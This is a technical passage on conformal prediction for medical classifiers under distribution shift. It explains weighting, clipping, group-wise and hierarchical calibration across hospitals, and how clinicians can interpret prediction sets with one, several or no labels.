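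The two collections were hard to tell apart by the genes that define the subtypes (AUROC 0.58), so all the weights were close to 1 and the weighted threshold was close to the ordinary one. But tumours in the second collection lay closer to the border between the subtypes. The median margin between the two subtype scores was 0.39 there and 0.61 in the original collection.

Data preparation may have hidden this difference. Yasar and colleagues standardized each gene separately within each collection, which gives every gene the same average in both. If their site classifier used the standardized values, it could barely have distinguished the collections, because logistic regression separates groups mainly by their averages.

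The calibration set also had only nine tumours of the rarer subtype, and reweighting nine scores can't produce a finite threshold above the largest. The full formula guards against this by also placing the new patient's own weight at an infinite score. With nearly equal weights, a new tumour would hold about a tenth of the subtype's total weight, more than the 5% of misses allowed, so every set would include that subtype. The study's description of the weighted method includes weights only for the calibration tumours, so the software probably left this safeguard out. Only recalibration on local tumours restored coverage.

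### Capping the weights

Developers often cap the weights, which is called *clipping*, so that a few cases don't have too much influence on the threshold. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), a group makes up 1 in 2,000 patients at the source site and about 1 in 100 at the new one, so its members have a weight of 21. A calibration set of 2,000 cases contains one such patient on average, and that patient counts as much as 21 ordinary ones. The threshold can therefore move noticeably depending on whether the set includes such a patient.

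A cap of 5 reduces this effect but under-represents the group. This lowers coverage by at most the average excess over the cap among source patients, here (21 − 5)/2,000 = 0.8 percentage points. The developer can compensate by aiming for 90.8% instead of 90%. Capping works well here because large weights are rare. In the age example, a third of the source patients have a weight of 2, so a cap of 1.5 has an average excess of 0.5/3, or about 17 points. The adjusted target would be 107%, so every set would have to contain every diagnosis.

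Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, turned this into a complete method. Earlier researchers usually estimated the weights first and capped them afterwards. Wang and Goel build the cap into the estimation, which makes the weights less prone to overfitting. They estimate the lost coverage from unlabelled source data, as one minus the average capped weight, and raise the coverage target by that amount. With a large enough calibration set, their guarantee applies to the specific threshold a hospital computes. The guarantee still depends on whether the chosen family of weight functions can represent the true weights, and the size of any error from that source is unknown.

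Wang and Goel tested the method on photographs of 182 animal species from automatic wildlife cameras. Moving to a new location resembles changing scanners because each location has its own camera and lighting. They computed the weights from a pre-trained network's summary of each photograph, as Lambert and colleagues did with MRI scans. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on 20 familiar locations and tested on 20 new ones, with a coverage target of 80%. The ordinary method's average coverage was well below the target. The weighted methods averaged close to 80% with or without the cap, but the capped version varied least from trial to trial. With caps as high as 40 or 80, coverage fell well below the target.

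### How accurate the weights must be

Errors in the weights can lower coverage by at most half their average size, a bound that Pournaderi credits to Lei and Candès. He proves that the actual loss is often much smaller, because only errors related to the nonconformity scores matter. For example, if the site classifier gives left-handed patients too much weight but the diagnostic classifier is equally reliable for left- and right-handed patients, coverage does not change.

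In one of his simulations, with five inputs and a 90% target, a flexible method estimated the weights badly. The largest estimated weight was 36, while the largest true weight was 4. The bound allowed a coverage loss of 19 percentage points, but the actual loss was 0.3 points. Without an added safety margin, the threshold fell slightly short of the target for about half of the calibration sets, as happens without weights too. Guaranteeing coverage for a single calibration set required a margin of almost 20 points with these estimated weights, so the guaranteed sets had to include every possible answer.

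Pournaderi also proves that every method of choosing a threshold from the calibration data loses precision by an amount that depends on the average squared weight. This supports using the effective sample size, which in large samples is the number of cases divided by that average. In the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.94, the average squared weight is about 126, so a large calibration set is about as informative as one 126 times smaller.

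Pournaderi's *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) examines the usual shortcut of training the site classifier on the calibration patients' own inputs, which makes the weights and scores dependent. For simple weight models such as logistic regression, this dependence does no harm in large samples. Coverage can even vary less than with the true weights, especially if the hospital has more unlabelled new patients than calibration cases.

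The paper also finds that the average squared weight must be finite for extra calibration cases to narrow the spread in coverage as fast as they would without weights. With more extreme weights, halving the spread can take eight or more times as many cases, instead of four. Developers who estimate the spread by resampling their data should refit the site classifier each time. If they trained it on separate data and keep its weights fixed, they will usually underestimate the uncertainty.

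### Reweighting by diagnosis

If the new site differs only in how common each disease is, the weights should depend on the diagnosis instead of the inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). The weight of a case with diagnosis y is

w(y) = share of y at the new site / share of y at the source site.

Suppose 10% of patients at the source site have the disease and 40% at the new site. Diseased cases get a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4 and healthy ones 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. In a calibration set of 90 healthy and 10 diseased patients, the healthy patients then have a total weight of 60 and the diseased patients 40, which matches the new site's proportions. In the earlier example, the old threshold covered 93% of healthy and 70% of diseased patients, so weighted coverage is 83.8%, and the developer raises the threshold until weighted coverage reaches 90%. The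 effective sample size is 50, and the ten diseased patients supply 40% of the weight.

The new patient's own weight now depends on the diagnosis being considered. For "diseased" it is 4, so the calibration cases at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 93.6 out of 100. For "healthy" it is 0.67, so a combined weight of 90.6 is enough.

The method needs no labelled patients from the new site, but it needs the new site's disease frequencies. These can come from past records, as Mehrtens and colleagues suggest, or from the classifier's predictions. If the classifier calls 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones positive, and it calls 38% of the new site's patients positive, then the prevalence there is (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 40%. This calculation gives the wrong prevalence if a new scanner changes how often the classifier calls healthy patients positive.

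Even with the correct frequencies, this method restores only overall coverage. In the lung-cancer study by Li and colleagues, coverage among patients who died was still far below overall coverage after a correction for the local death rate.

### Shifts that input weights can't repair

Weights based on inputs correct for a change in which patients arrive, but not for a change in how the same inputs relate to the diagnosis. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the coverage guarantee requires the covariate-shift assumption to hold and the weights to be known or well approximated.

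Prevalence shift breaks that assumption. Suppose half of the source patients with a certain X-ray appearance have pneumonia. If pneumonia's share of patients is 10% at the source and 40% at the new hospital, but X-rays of patients with and without it look the same as before, the odds of pneumonia for that appearance are six times as high, and 86% of such patients now have it. Input weights would give these X-rays more weight but still treat half of them as pneumonia-free. Reweighting by diagnosis would correct this, but the unlabelled X-rays alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred.

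Neither kind of weight corrects for differences in labelling. If the new hospital sees the same mix of spinal scans as the old one but uses a lower cutoff for severe narrowing, every input weight is 1 and the prediction sets don't change. Reweighting by diagnosis would count the old severe cases more, but scans that fall between the two cutoffs would still be labelled moderate in the calibration set. A change in test ordering can cause a similar problem, because the same lactate value may come from sicker patients at a hospital that measures it selectively.

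Weighting also cannot make up for types of patients missing from the source data. If the source site never treated children, the calibration set has no children to weight more heavily. The density ratio for a child is infinite, so a correct calculation returns every diagnosis. But if the developer caps the site classifier's probabilities at 0.99, a child's weight is at most 99. With a large enough calibration set, the threshold is then finite, and the child gets a short list of diagnoses based entirely on data from adults.

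## Separate thresholds for patient groups and hospitals

Reweighting adjusts the threshold to the new site's mix of patients, so it needs an estimate of that mix. *Group-wise calibration*, also called Mondrian calibration, doesn't need this estimate. The developer divides the calibration cases into groups, for example patients under 60 and those 60 or older, and runs the standard procedure separately on each group. A new patient gets their group's threshold.

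In the earlier age example, a single threshold of 0.80 covered younger patients better than older ones, so coverage fell at a site with more older patients. Suppose 90% of younger patients have true-label scores at or below 0.72, and 90% of older patients have scores at or below 0.91. Using these scores as the two groups' thresholds gives 90% coverage in each group, and therefore at any site, whatever its age mix.

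The groups can also be diagnoses. Nobody knows a new patient's diagnosis yet, so the procedure compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with the threshold for that diagnosis.

### Shifts inside a group

The guarantee for a group holds if its calibration patients and new patients are exchangeable, and moving to another hospital can break that condition. If older patients at the new hospital have more additional illnesses, perhaps only 78% of their scores are at or below 0.91. Coverage of older patients is then 78%, even with the threshold set for their age group.

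A bound proved by You and colleagues separates the sources of error in a group's coverage. With one shared threshold, coverage can miss the target because the group's scores differ from those of other groups, and because they differ between the calibration sites and the new site. Group thresholds remove the error due to group differences but not the error due to site differences. They also add some random error, because each threshold is based on fewer cases.

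A developer can set separate thresholds only for groups with enough calibration cases. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian* that a guarantee for a broad group can hide large differences within it. Finer groups would fix that, but Mehrtens and colleagues note that a full guarantee needs a separate calibration set for every combination of attributes and diagnosis. Two sexes, six skin types and seven diagnoses make 84 groups, each with its own minimum number of cases.

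In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) found that standard sets under-covered several patient groups in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and that methods protecting those groups often returned much larger sets. Their method learns the groups, using a network that describes each patient as a blend of a few typical score distributions. It then converts each score to a percentile of the patient's blend and applies one threshold to the percentiles for all patients. This reduced coverage gaps between groups, with sets of similar or smaller size than those of competing methods. The method guarantees only overall coverage, so coverage for any particular group depends on how well the network learned the distributions.

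### Grouping patients by missing measurements

The most detailed test of group-wise calibration across hospitals is the study of intensive-care deaths by You and colleagues. Because hospitals differ in what they measure, the researchers wanted to protect patients whose records lack a particular measurement. They used the 82 eICU hospitals described earlier and 58,879 MIMIC-IV patients from six care units at one hospital.

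For eICU, they assigned about 60% of the hospitals to training, 10% to choosing the groups, 10% to calibration and 20% to testing, and repeated the experiment with ten different assignments. For MIMIC-IV, they tested on each care unit in turn. Each time, they chose the measurement whose recording rate varied most across the sites set aside for choosing groups, and grouped patients by whether their records contained it. In eICU, this was urine output in five assignments and the highest bicarbonate level in the other five.

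They then measured coverage in the two groups against a 90% target. The *worst-group gap* is the larger of the two groups' distances from 90%, whether above or below. The table gives average gaps in percentage points, including those for a rival method that divides patients into three groups by predicted risk of death.

| Data and model | One threshold | Thresholds by missing measurement | Thresholds by predicted risk |
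|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| eICU, boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Grouping by missing measurement reduced the gap in all six settings, by a median of 1.9 points. The reduction for the eICU trees was only 0.3 points and could be due to chance, since the two methods gave different prediction sets to only about 1% of patients. It came from less over-coverage, as the average shortfall below 90% was 1.7 points with either method.

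Grouping by predicted risk did better in five of the six settings, even though the gap was defined by the missing measurement. It also did better when You and colleagues looked for the worst gap among all the groups that any eligible measurement defines. For the eICU trees, that gap was 11.6 points with grouping by missing measurement and 2.0 points with grouping by risk. This is probably because predicted risk separates easy patients from hard ones directly, while a missing measurement is only an indirect sign of difficulty. Grouping by risk produced slightly larger sets, with 1.03 labels on average instead of 0.95.

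Grouping patients by predicted risk doesn't guarantee coverage for those who lack a given measurement, and patients can change groups whenever the developer updates the model that predicts their risk. Groups based on which measurements are missing don't change with these updates, because they depend only on the patient's record.

### Thresholds for each outcome

Grouping patients by missing measurement or by risk still left coverage low among those who died. For the eICU trees, coverage of deaths was about 16% with one threshold or with grouping by missing measurement, and 51% with grouping by risk. Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors raised it to 90%, but 25% of patients got both labels.

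Despite that average, the sets still never included death for patients in the lowest third of predicted risk who died. You et al. therefore tried six thresholds, one for each combination of risk group and outcome. Coverage was then close to or above 90% in all six combinations, but 64% of patients got both labels. Many of them got both labels so that the sets would cover low-risk patients who died, who made up only 23 to 60 of the roughly 20,000 test patients in each assignment.

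In MIMIC-IV, with separate thresholds for deaths and survivors, the trees covered 91.0% of deaths in the unfamiliar care units but only 86.6% of survivors. Overall coverage was 87.1%, lower than the 90.4% with one shared threshold. The distribution of survivors' scores evidently shifted between care units, even within a single hospital.

### When hospitals' errors cancel out

The table gives gaps for test patients pooled across all hospitals. When You and colleagues calculated the gap separately at each of 76 eICU hospitals and averaged the results, the gain from grouping by missing measurement shrank from 1.9 to 0.45 points for the logistic regression and from 1.2 to 0.04 for the neural network. For the trees, a gain of 0.3 points became a loss of 0.2.

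Suppose that, among patients with no urine measurement, the prediction sets include the right answer 98% of the time at hospital A and 82% at hospital B, which is 8 points above and 8 points below the 90% target. If each hospital has 200 such patients, pooled coverage is exactly 90% and the pooled gap is zero, even though the sets for these patients at hospital B omit the right answer 18% of the time. This offsetting of errors between hospitals is called *cancellation*.

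Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where the group is common, an effect You and colleagues call *weighting*. Suppose each hospital treats 1,000 patients, but A has 300 without the measurement and B has 100. Pooled coverage of these patients is (300 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.82)/400 = 94%, an error of +4 points. If the hospitals counted equally, since they treat the same number of patients, the error would be zero. The difference equals the covariance, across hospitals, between the group's relative share of patients and its coverage error.

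The remaining effect is *worst-group switching*. Suppose the error at hospital A is 6 points for patients without the measurement and 2 points for those with it, and the reverse at hospital B. Each group's error averages 4 points across the hospitals, but the worst group at each hospital has an error of 6 points.

The table applies this decomposition to the eICU hospitals that had patients in both groups. It shows the change in the gap, in points, when thresholds by missing measurement replace one shared threshold. Negative numbers are improvements.

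| Model | Change in pooled gap | Weighting | Cancellation | Worst-group switching | Change in within-hospital gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.08 | +0.30 | +1.14 | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Boosted trees | −0.52 | +0.71 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Neural network | −1.24 | +0.47 | +0.63 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Weighting alone reversed the result for the trees. Cancellation removed most of the gain for the logistic regression and just over half of it for the neural network.

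Some of the cancellation is probably random noise. Several hospitals had fewer than 40 patients in one of the groups. With 40 patients and a true coverage of 90%, measured coverage has a standard deviation of almost five percentage points. These errors average out in a pool of thousands, but within one hospital they can hide a real difference between two methods. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, none of the three within-hospital changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the reversal for the trees does not show that grouping harms patients.

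Noise is only part of the explanation. You et al. constructed an example with two hospitals, two groups, unlimited data and no shift. Group thresholds gave each group exactly 90% coverage overall, yet each hospital covered 80% of one group and 100% of the other. A vendor's report of good coverage for every patient group, pooled over many hospitals, is therefore weak evidence about coverage at any one hospital.

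You and colleagues made much less cautious claims in the abstract of an earlier conference version, where they reported that their method halved the largest gap across hospitals, from 2.8–4.4 points to 1.5–2.1, with less than a 1% change in set size. That abstract leaves out the stronger results from grouping by risk and the smaller gains within hospitals. In the September 2026 version, the gap for the eICU trees falls by only about a tenth. For that model, a randomly chosen measurement did slightly better than the one their rule selected (2.2 against 2.6 points), and they now call the rule a heuristic.

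### An unknown mix of known populations

Sometimes a developer has labelled cases from several populations, such as a screening clinic and a cancer centre, and expects a new site to treat some mixture of the two. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, combine the calibration scores of the populations for each new patient. They train a *domain classifier* to estimate, from the patient's inputs, the probability λₖ that the patient comes from population k. The threshold is the smallest q for which

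Σₖ λₖ × mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases from population k and mₖ(q) is how many of them score at most q.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases from each place, and 95 of the clinic's cases and 80 of the cancer centre's have scores of 0.80 or less. If the domain classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of belonging to the clinic's population, the sum at 0.80 is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92, which is enough for a 90% target. For a patient with a 30% chance, the sum is 0.845, which is below the target, so the threshold must rise. A second version averages the probabilities over a batch of unlabelled patients from the new site and gives them all the same threshold.

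On image collections with simulated mixtures, these methods kept coverage close to the target, while the standard method's coverage was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The tests were not clinical, and the guarantee depends on two demanding conditions. The domain classifier's probabilities must be correct at the new site, at least on average, and the new site must be a mixture of the known populations.

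The correct probability that a patient belongs to a given population depends on the new site's mix of populations, which is unknown. Suppose a certain kind of image is equally common among the clinic's patients and the cancer centre's. The probability that such an image comes from the clinic's kind of patient is 50% at a site with an equal mix, but 90% at a site where that kind of patient is nine times as common. The problem is small only when the inputs almost identify the population. A new scanner creates a separate problem, because its images may resemble none of the old populations. The classifier's probabilities must add up to one, so it still divides them among those populations.

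### Auditing the old classifier

A developer who has some labelled cases from the new site can group cases by where the old classifier fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train an *audit model* on half of the local cases to estimate the chance that the old classifier's first choice is right for a given input. They calibrate on the other half.

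When there are only two possible diagnoses, the audit model's estimate can replace the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a tissue patch a 0.98 probability of tumour, but the audit model estimates that the classifier is right on only 60% of such patches. The new probabilities are 0.60 for tumour and 0.40 for normal tissue. With the simple score and a threshold of 0.65, the set changes from {tumour} to {tumour, normal}. This version guarantees only overall coverage. Another version keeps the classifier's scores, uses the audit model to group patients by how reliable the classifier is for them, and guarantees coverage for each group.

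Zhou and colleagues tested the method on CAMELYON17, the lymph-node dataset where Mehrtens and colleagues had measured a loss of coverage. They trained the old classifier on one hospital's slides, then built a target population with 90% of its patches from that hospital and 10% from another. They had between 200 and 2,000 labelled patches from this mixture.

Every method reached 90% coverage overall, as expected from the ranking argument after local calibration. But the standard method under-covered the patches on which the classifier was unreliable. The audited sets covered those patches better and were about the same size on average as the standard sets. Retraining the classifier on the local patches gave larger sets for all patches. The researchers report averages over 30 random splits, mainly in graphs.

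This test was easy to pass because nine in ten patches came from the familiar hospital. The prediction sets could have left out the correct label for every patch from the other hospital and still reached 90% coverage overall. The calibration and test patches also probably shared slides, as in the earlier lymph-node experiment. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, which is hard to train when labels are few and the half of the data used for calibration can't be used for training.

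### A hospital nobody has seen before

A vendor can promise coverage at a hospital before collecting any data there if the hospitals themselves are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could have been any member of the same collection. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) set out the first methods for this. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) developed a simpler one, *hierarchical conformal prediction*, in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*.

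The developer sets aside K hospitals that supplied no training data. Each gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its patients, so a hospital with 10,000 patients counts as much as one with 100. The new hospital gets the remaining 1/(K + 1), and the method treats its scores as infinite because they are unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

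The K known hospitals have a total weight of K/(K + 1), so the threshold is finite only if K/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − α. This requires at least 9 hospitals for a 90% target and at least 19 for a 95% target. With eight hospitals and a 90% target, the total weight is 8/9, or 88.9%, so every set would list every diagnosis, however many patients those hospitals supplied.

The threshold becomes less extreme as the number of hospitals increases. The middle column gives the share of calibration scores, weighting each hospital equally, that must be at or below the threshold.

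| Calibration hospitals | Share of scores the threshold must cover, 90% target | Share of scores the threshold must cover, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no finite threshold | no finite threshold |
| 9 | 100% | no finite threshold |
| 10 | 99% | no finite threshold |
| 20 | 94.5% | 99.75% |
| 50 | 91.8% | 96.9% |

With nine hospitals, the threshold is the highest score of any patient at any of them, so the sets would usually be too large to be useful. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with an 80% target and found coverage of 85.5% with ten calibration groups and 81.3% with fifty.

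The guarantee averages over hospitals as well as patients, because it concerns the chance that the prediction set contains the correct diagnosis for one patient at one randomly drawn hospital. Nineteen hospitals with 94% coverage and one with 14% would satisfy a 90% guarantee. A hospital that buys the software can't tell from the guarantee whether its own coverage is 94% or 14%.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets contain the right answer for at least 1 − α of the new hospital's patients. The method computes the standard threshold at each calibration hospital, then uses one of the highest for the new hospital. With 19 hospitals and δ = 0.1, it uses the 18th smallest, which is the second most cautious. Duchi and colleagues found that these sets could be larger than necessary,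 and that a little information from the new site helped to shrink them.

In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) combine a few labelled cases from the new site with labelled cases from other sites. They predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in Californian districts, using 20 other districts as reference data and aiming for 90% coverage. Without local cases, coverage was 98.3%. With 20 local cases, coverage was 93.8% and the intervals were 67% narrower.

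Much of that improvement came from adjusting the predictions to local incomes, so a fixed diagnostic classifier would benefit less. Twenty local cases are enough for ordinary recalibration at a 90% target if the hospital leaves the classifier unchanged. The method also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its data, but large hospitals often receive the sickest patients.

Exchangeability between hospitals is a strong assumption. A new American community hospital might resemble a draw from the 82 hospitals in eICU, but a clinic in another country would not. Hospitals that share their data may also differ from those that don't. Large collections make the approach more practical. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) used 61,538 patients from 3,793 American hospitals and reached its target coverage on average. Its researchers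 warn that coverage could still fall short among patients with the most uncertain predictions, and suggest a separate threshold for each fifth of patients, ranked by uncertainty.

### Skin tone and other demographic groups

Lu and colleagues tested separate thresholds by skin tone on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. Each photograph is rated on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, from the lightest skin to the darkest. At a 90% coverage target, coverage differed little between skin types to begin with. Separate thresholds reduced their measure of disparity from 0.026 to 0.024 with adaptive prediction sets, and from 0.026 to 0.022 with a variant that discourages long lists. At an 80% target, it fell from 0.035 to 0.029 and from 0.037 to 0.028, respectively.

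The differences in set size grew much more. At the 90% target, the same kind of measure for set size rose from 3.5 to 9.7 with adaptive sets and from 3.6 to 9.1 with the variant. Patients with the lightest and the darkest skin got the largest sets. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a higher rate of malignant lesions in light-skinned patients and to the scarcity of images of the darkest skin, about 4% of the collection. Scarcity could enlarge the sets because the classifier learns less about these patients and because their threshold is based on few cases.

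Lu and colleagues see the longer lists as an honest signal of greater uncertainty, but it is less clear whether they help the patients. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomized trials in which equal coverage led to unequal results between groups when people used prediction sets as decision aids. This is probably because a list of fifteen conditions helps a doctor less than a list of five, so the groups that are hardest to classify get the least useful advice.

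The skin-tone experiment calibrated and tested on a single collection, so it shows the drawbacks of equal coverage only when both sets of data come from the same source. It does not show whether thresholds set by skin tone would still work at another clinic with different cameras and lighting. They may not, since even the thresholds for survivors in the intensive-care results did not carry over fully between the care units of one hospital.

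## What one, several or no labels tell a clinician

Prediction sets usually get longer when the classifier is less sure, so developers present longer sets as a warning. A clinician might take a single label as an answer, two or three as a reason for more tests, and an empty set as a sign that the case is unusual. The coverage target doesn't guarantee that any of these readings is correct, because it applies to the average over sets of all sizes.

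### A single label has no guarantee of its own

Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two possible answers and a 90% coverage target. In one clinic, 80% of patients get one correct label, 10% get both labels and 10% get one wrong label. In another clinic, 90% get both labels and 10% get one wrong label. Coverage is 90% in both, but single labels are right 89% of the time in the first clinic and never in the second.

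A set with both labels always contains the right one. So if no set is empty, the only sets that miss the right label are those with a single, wrong label. At 90% coverage, ten of every 100 patients get a single, wrong label, regardless of how many get a single label.

| Patients who get one label | Wrong single labels per 100 patients | Share of single labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10% |
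| 90% | 10 | 11% |
| 50% | 10 | 20% |
| 20% | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 100% |

If no set was empty, the average set size in the fatty-liver study from Guangzhou implies that 88% of patients got one label, and about one in ten of those labels was wrong. A two-answer test with the same coverage can do little better.

The coverage target limits the share of all patients who get a wrong single label, since each of them counts as a miss. This limit no longer holds at a new site, and a rise in errors may not change the mix of set sizes. Suppose the first clinic buys a new scanner and, out of every 100 patients, 15 who would have got the right single label now get a wrong one. Doctors still see 90 single labels and 10 double ones per 100 patients, but coverage has fallen from 90% to 75%.

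Such errors can look confident because the classifier must divide all its probability among the diagnoses on its list, no matter how strange the image is. In Boston, more than three quarters of the single labels from the logistic regression for kidney disease were wrong.

### Several labels

A prediction set is useful if it excludes a diagnosis that would change the patient's treatment, so its length alone can mislead. The sets {naevus, benign keratosis} and {naevus, melanoma} both have two labels, but the first contains only benign conditions, while the second leaves open whether the patient needs surgery. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin diagnoses into benign and malignant, most sets no longer separated the two groups at high coverage targets.

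A set with several labels can also point to the next test. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer patient whose set contained the label "indeterminate" and two subtypes that differ in the level of HER2, a protein that some drugs target. The set shows that the patient's HER2 level is uncertain, and a further laboratory test can address this before treatment.

The same study reports that the sets still contained the right label for 79.7% of the cases that the classifiers got wrong, across four tasks with more than two classes. This figure sounds like a separate benefit, but it largely restates the coverage. If the sets always include the classifier's first choice, then

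coverage = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × rescue rate,

where the rescue rate is the share of wrong first choices for which the set contains the right label. With 60% accuracy and 92% coverage, the rescue rate is 80%. Sets that list every diagnosis have a rescue rate of 100%, so the figure means little without the set size.

### Two diagnoses, four possible outputs

A test for a tumour can return only {tumour}, {normal}, both labels or neither. The set with both labels excludes nothing, so in practice it is an abstention. An empty set also gives the clinician no diagnosis.

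With the simple score, the threshold alone determines whether an uncertain patient gets both labels or neither. Suppose a patient's probabilities are 0.55 for tumour and 0.45 for normal tissue. If the threshold is 0.60, a label needs a probability of at least 0.40, so the patient gets both labels. If the threshold is 0.40, a label needs at least 0.60, so the patient gets neither. The classifier's probabilities are the same in both cases, although two labels look like caution and an empty set looks like an alarm. A threshold above 0.5 never produces an empty set, and one below 0.5 never produces a set with both labels.

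### What an empty set means

An empty set can mean that the image is unfamiliar, or only that the coverage target is lower than the classifier's accuracy. The second cause can affect many patients. Suppose the classifier's first choice is right for 95% of patients and the hospital sets a 90% target. With the simple score, the first choice is always the first label to enter the set, so a set that leaves out a correct first choice must be empty. If coverage is exactly 90%, at least 5% of patients get an empty set even though the classifier's first choice was right for them.

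*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* shows this effect. With a 95% target, the simple score gave an average of 1.60 to 1.85 labels per image, depending on the network. With an 80% target on the same images, the average was 0.92 to 0.95, so at least 5% to 8% of the sets were empty.

A hospital can learn something from its rate of empty sets if it knows the rate at the source site for the same target. For example, the jump in empty sets from the boosted-tree kidney classifier in Boston was too large to result from a loose target. An empty set for a single patient is still ambiguous. Adaptive prediction sets are never empty, so even an unusual case gets at least one label.

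### Keeping only the single labels

Some developers accept predictions with one label, send the other cases to a person, and expect the accepted predictions to be more accurate. Mehrtens and colleagues call this an incorrect use of conformal prediction, and the publications they criticize include the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues. They agree that single labels are often more accurate than the rest. In their skin-lesion test, coverage among single-label sets was above the target, while coverage at other set sizes varied considerably. They object that the extra accuracy comes from the network's confidence, and that conformal prediction controls neither the accuracy nor the number of single labels. A hospital could accept the most confident predictions instead.

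This argument holds exactly with two diagnoses and the simple score. For thresholds above 0.5, a set has one label when the larger probability exceeds the threshold, so keeping the single labels is the same as keeping every case above a confidence cutoff. The conformal procedure chooses that cutoff to reach a coverage target, which is an odd way to choose it if the aim is accuracy among accepted cases. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend other methods that do guarantee that accuracy.

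With more than two possible diagnoses, the set size adds some information to the highest probability. Suppose a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. A patient with probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 gets two labels, while a patient with one diagnosis at 0.60 and four at 0.10 gets one. The highest probability is the same for both patients, but the first has a serious rival diagnosis, which a clinician would probably want to know.

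In a breast-density study, Lu and colleagues removed every mammogram whose prediction set contained all four density categories. At a 95% coverage target, this raised agreement with radiologists from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The filter removed 56% of the predictions, and coverage among the remaining ones was about seven points below the target.

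Coverage fell because the filter removed only sets with all four categories, which always include the correct one. All the misses were therefore among the 44% of mammograms that remained. If 5% of all sets missed, the miss rate among the remaining sets is 5/44, or 11.4%, which gives coverage of 88.6%. After filtering, the model's first choice is more often correct, but the sets are less likely to include the correct category, so a doctor who still assumes 95% coverage will trust them too much.

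Set size therefore worked as a practical signal, but filtering by it left many cases unanswered. Lu and colleagues reported this result only for mammograms from the collection that supplied the training and calibration data. The same filter would probably have removed more of the dense mammograms at the outside hospital, where sets with all four labels were more common.

### The sets are not personalised

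In her blog post on misinterpretations, Jessica objects to a *Nature Medicine* commentary that described conformal prediction as providing personalized measures of uncertainty. A patient's photograph determines which labels are in the set, but the chance that the set contains that patient's true diagnosis may be much higher or lower than 90%.

One reader of the post suggested a more modest interpretation, that a patient with both labels can't be classified at the chosen level of accuracy. Jessica accepted this as long as nobody takes it to mean that the probability for that patient is known. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* compares that mistake to a common misreading of 95% confidence intervals, in which people apply the 95% to the one interval in front of them.

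That paper's second objection is that a prediction set leaves the doctor to choose a strategy, such as acting on the most dangerous diagnosis listed or testing for all of them. The set {naevus, melanoma} doesn't show which diagnosis is more likely or by how much. An accurate 5% probability of melanoma could justify a biopsy, because a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy. The paper cites a proof that prediction sets are the best form of advice for people who want to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible. Many clinical decisions are less cautious, because tests and treatments also do harm.

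### Comparing sets with the opinions of several experts

If a prediction set resembles a differential diagnosis, experts should consider its labels plausible. The cervical-smear study tested this with 301 smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. The researchers trained three networks to classify small image tiles as normal, low-grade change, high-grade change or artefact. Four experts each gave one label to every tile in a test set of 438 tiles from 25 slides. The experts often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.32.

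At a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of tiles, depending on the network and the score, and held 1.6 to 2.5 labels on average. The results were much worse when the researchers compared the sets with all the labels that the four experts had given:

- Between 18% and 37% of the labels in an average set were ones that no expert had chosen.
- Between 21% and 32% of the experts' labels for an average tile were missing from the set.
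- Over all targets, networks and scores, the set matched the experts' labels exactly for about a third of the tiles.

Requiring an exact match is a strict test. Each expert could give only one label, so a second choice they considered plausible doesn't count, and four other experts might have produced a different list. The method is also designed only to include the true label. The first figure matters more for daily use because it means a doctor can't assume every diagnosis the method lists deserves follow-up.

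The size of the sets reflected the experts' disagreement better than the contents did. With adaptive sets on one network, 92.9% of tiles had as many labels in the set as there were different labels from the experts, but only 29% had the same labels. Agreement on size was as low as 57.5% for another combination of network and score, so a developer would have to check it for each classifier.

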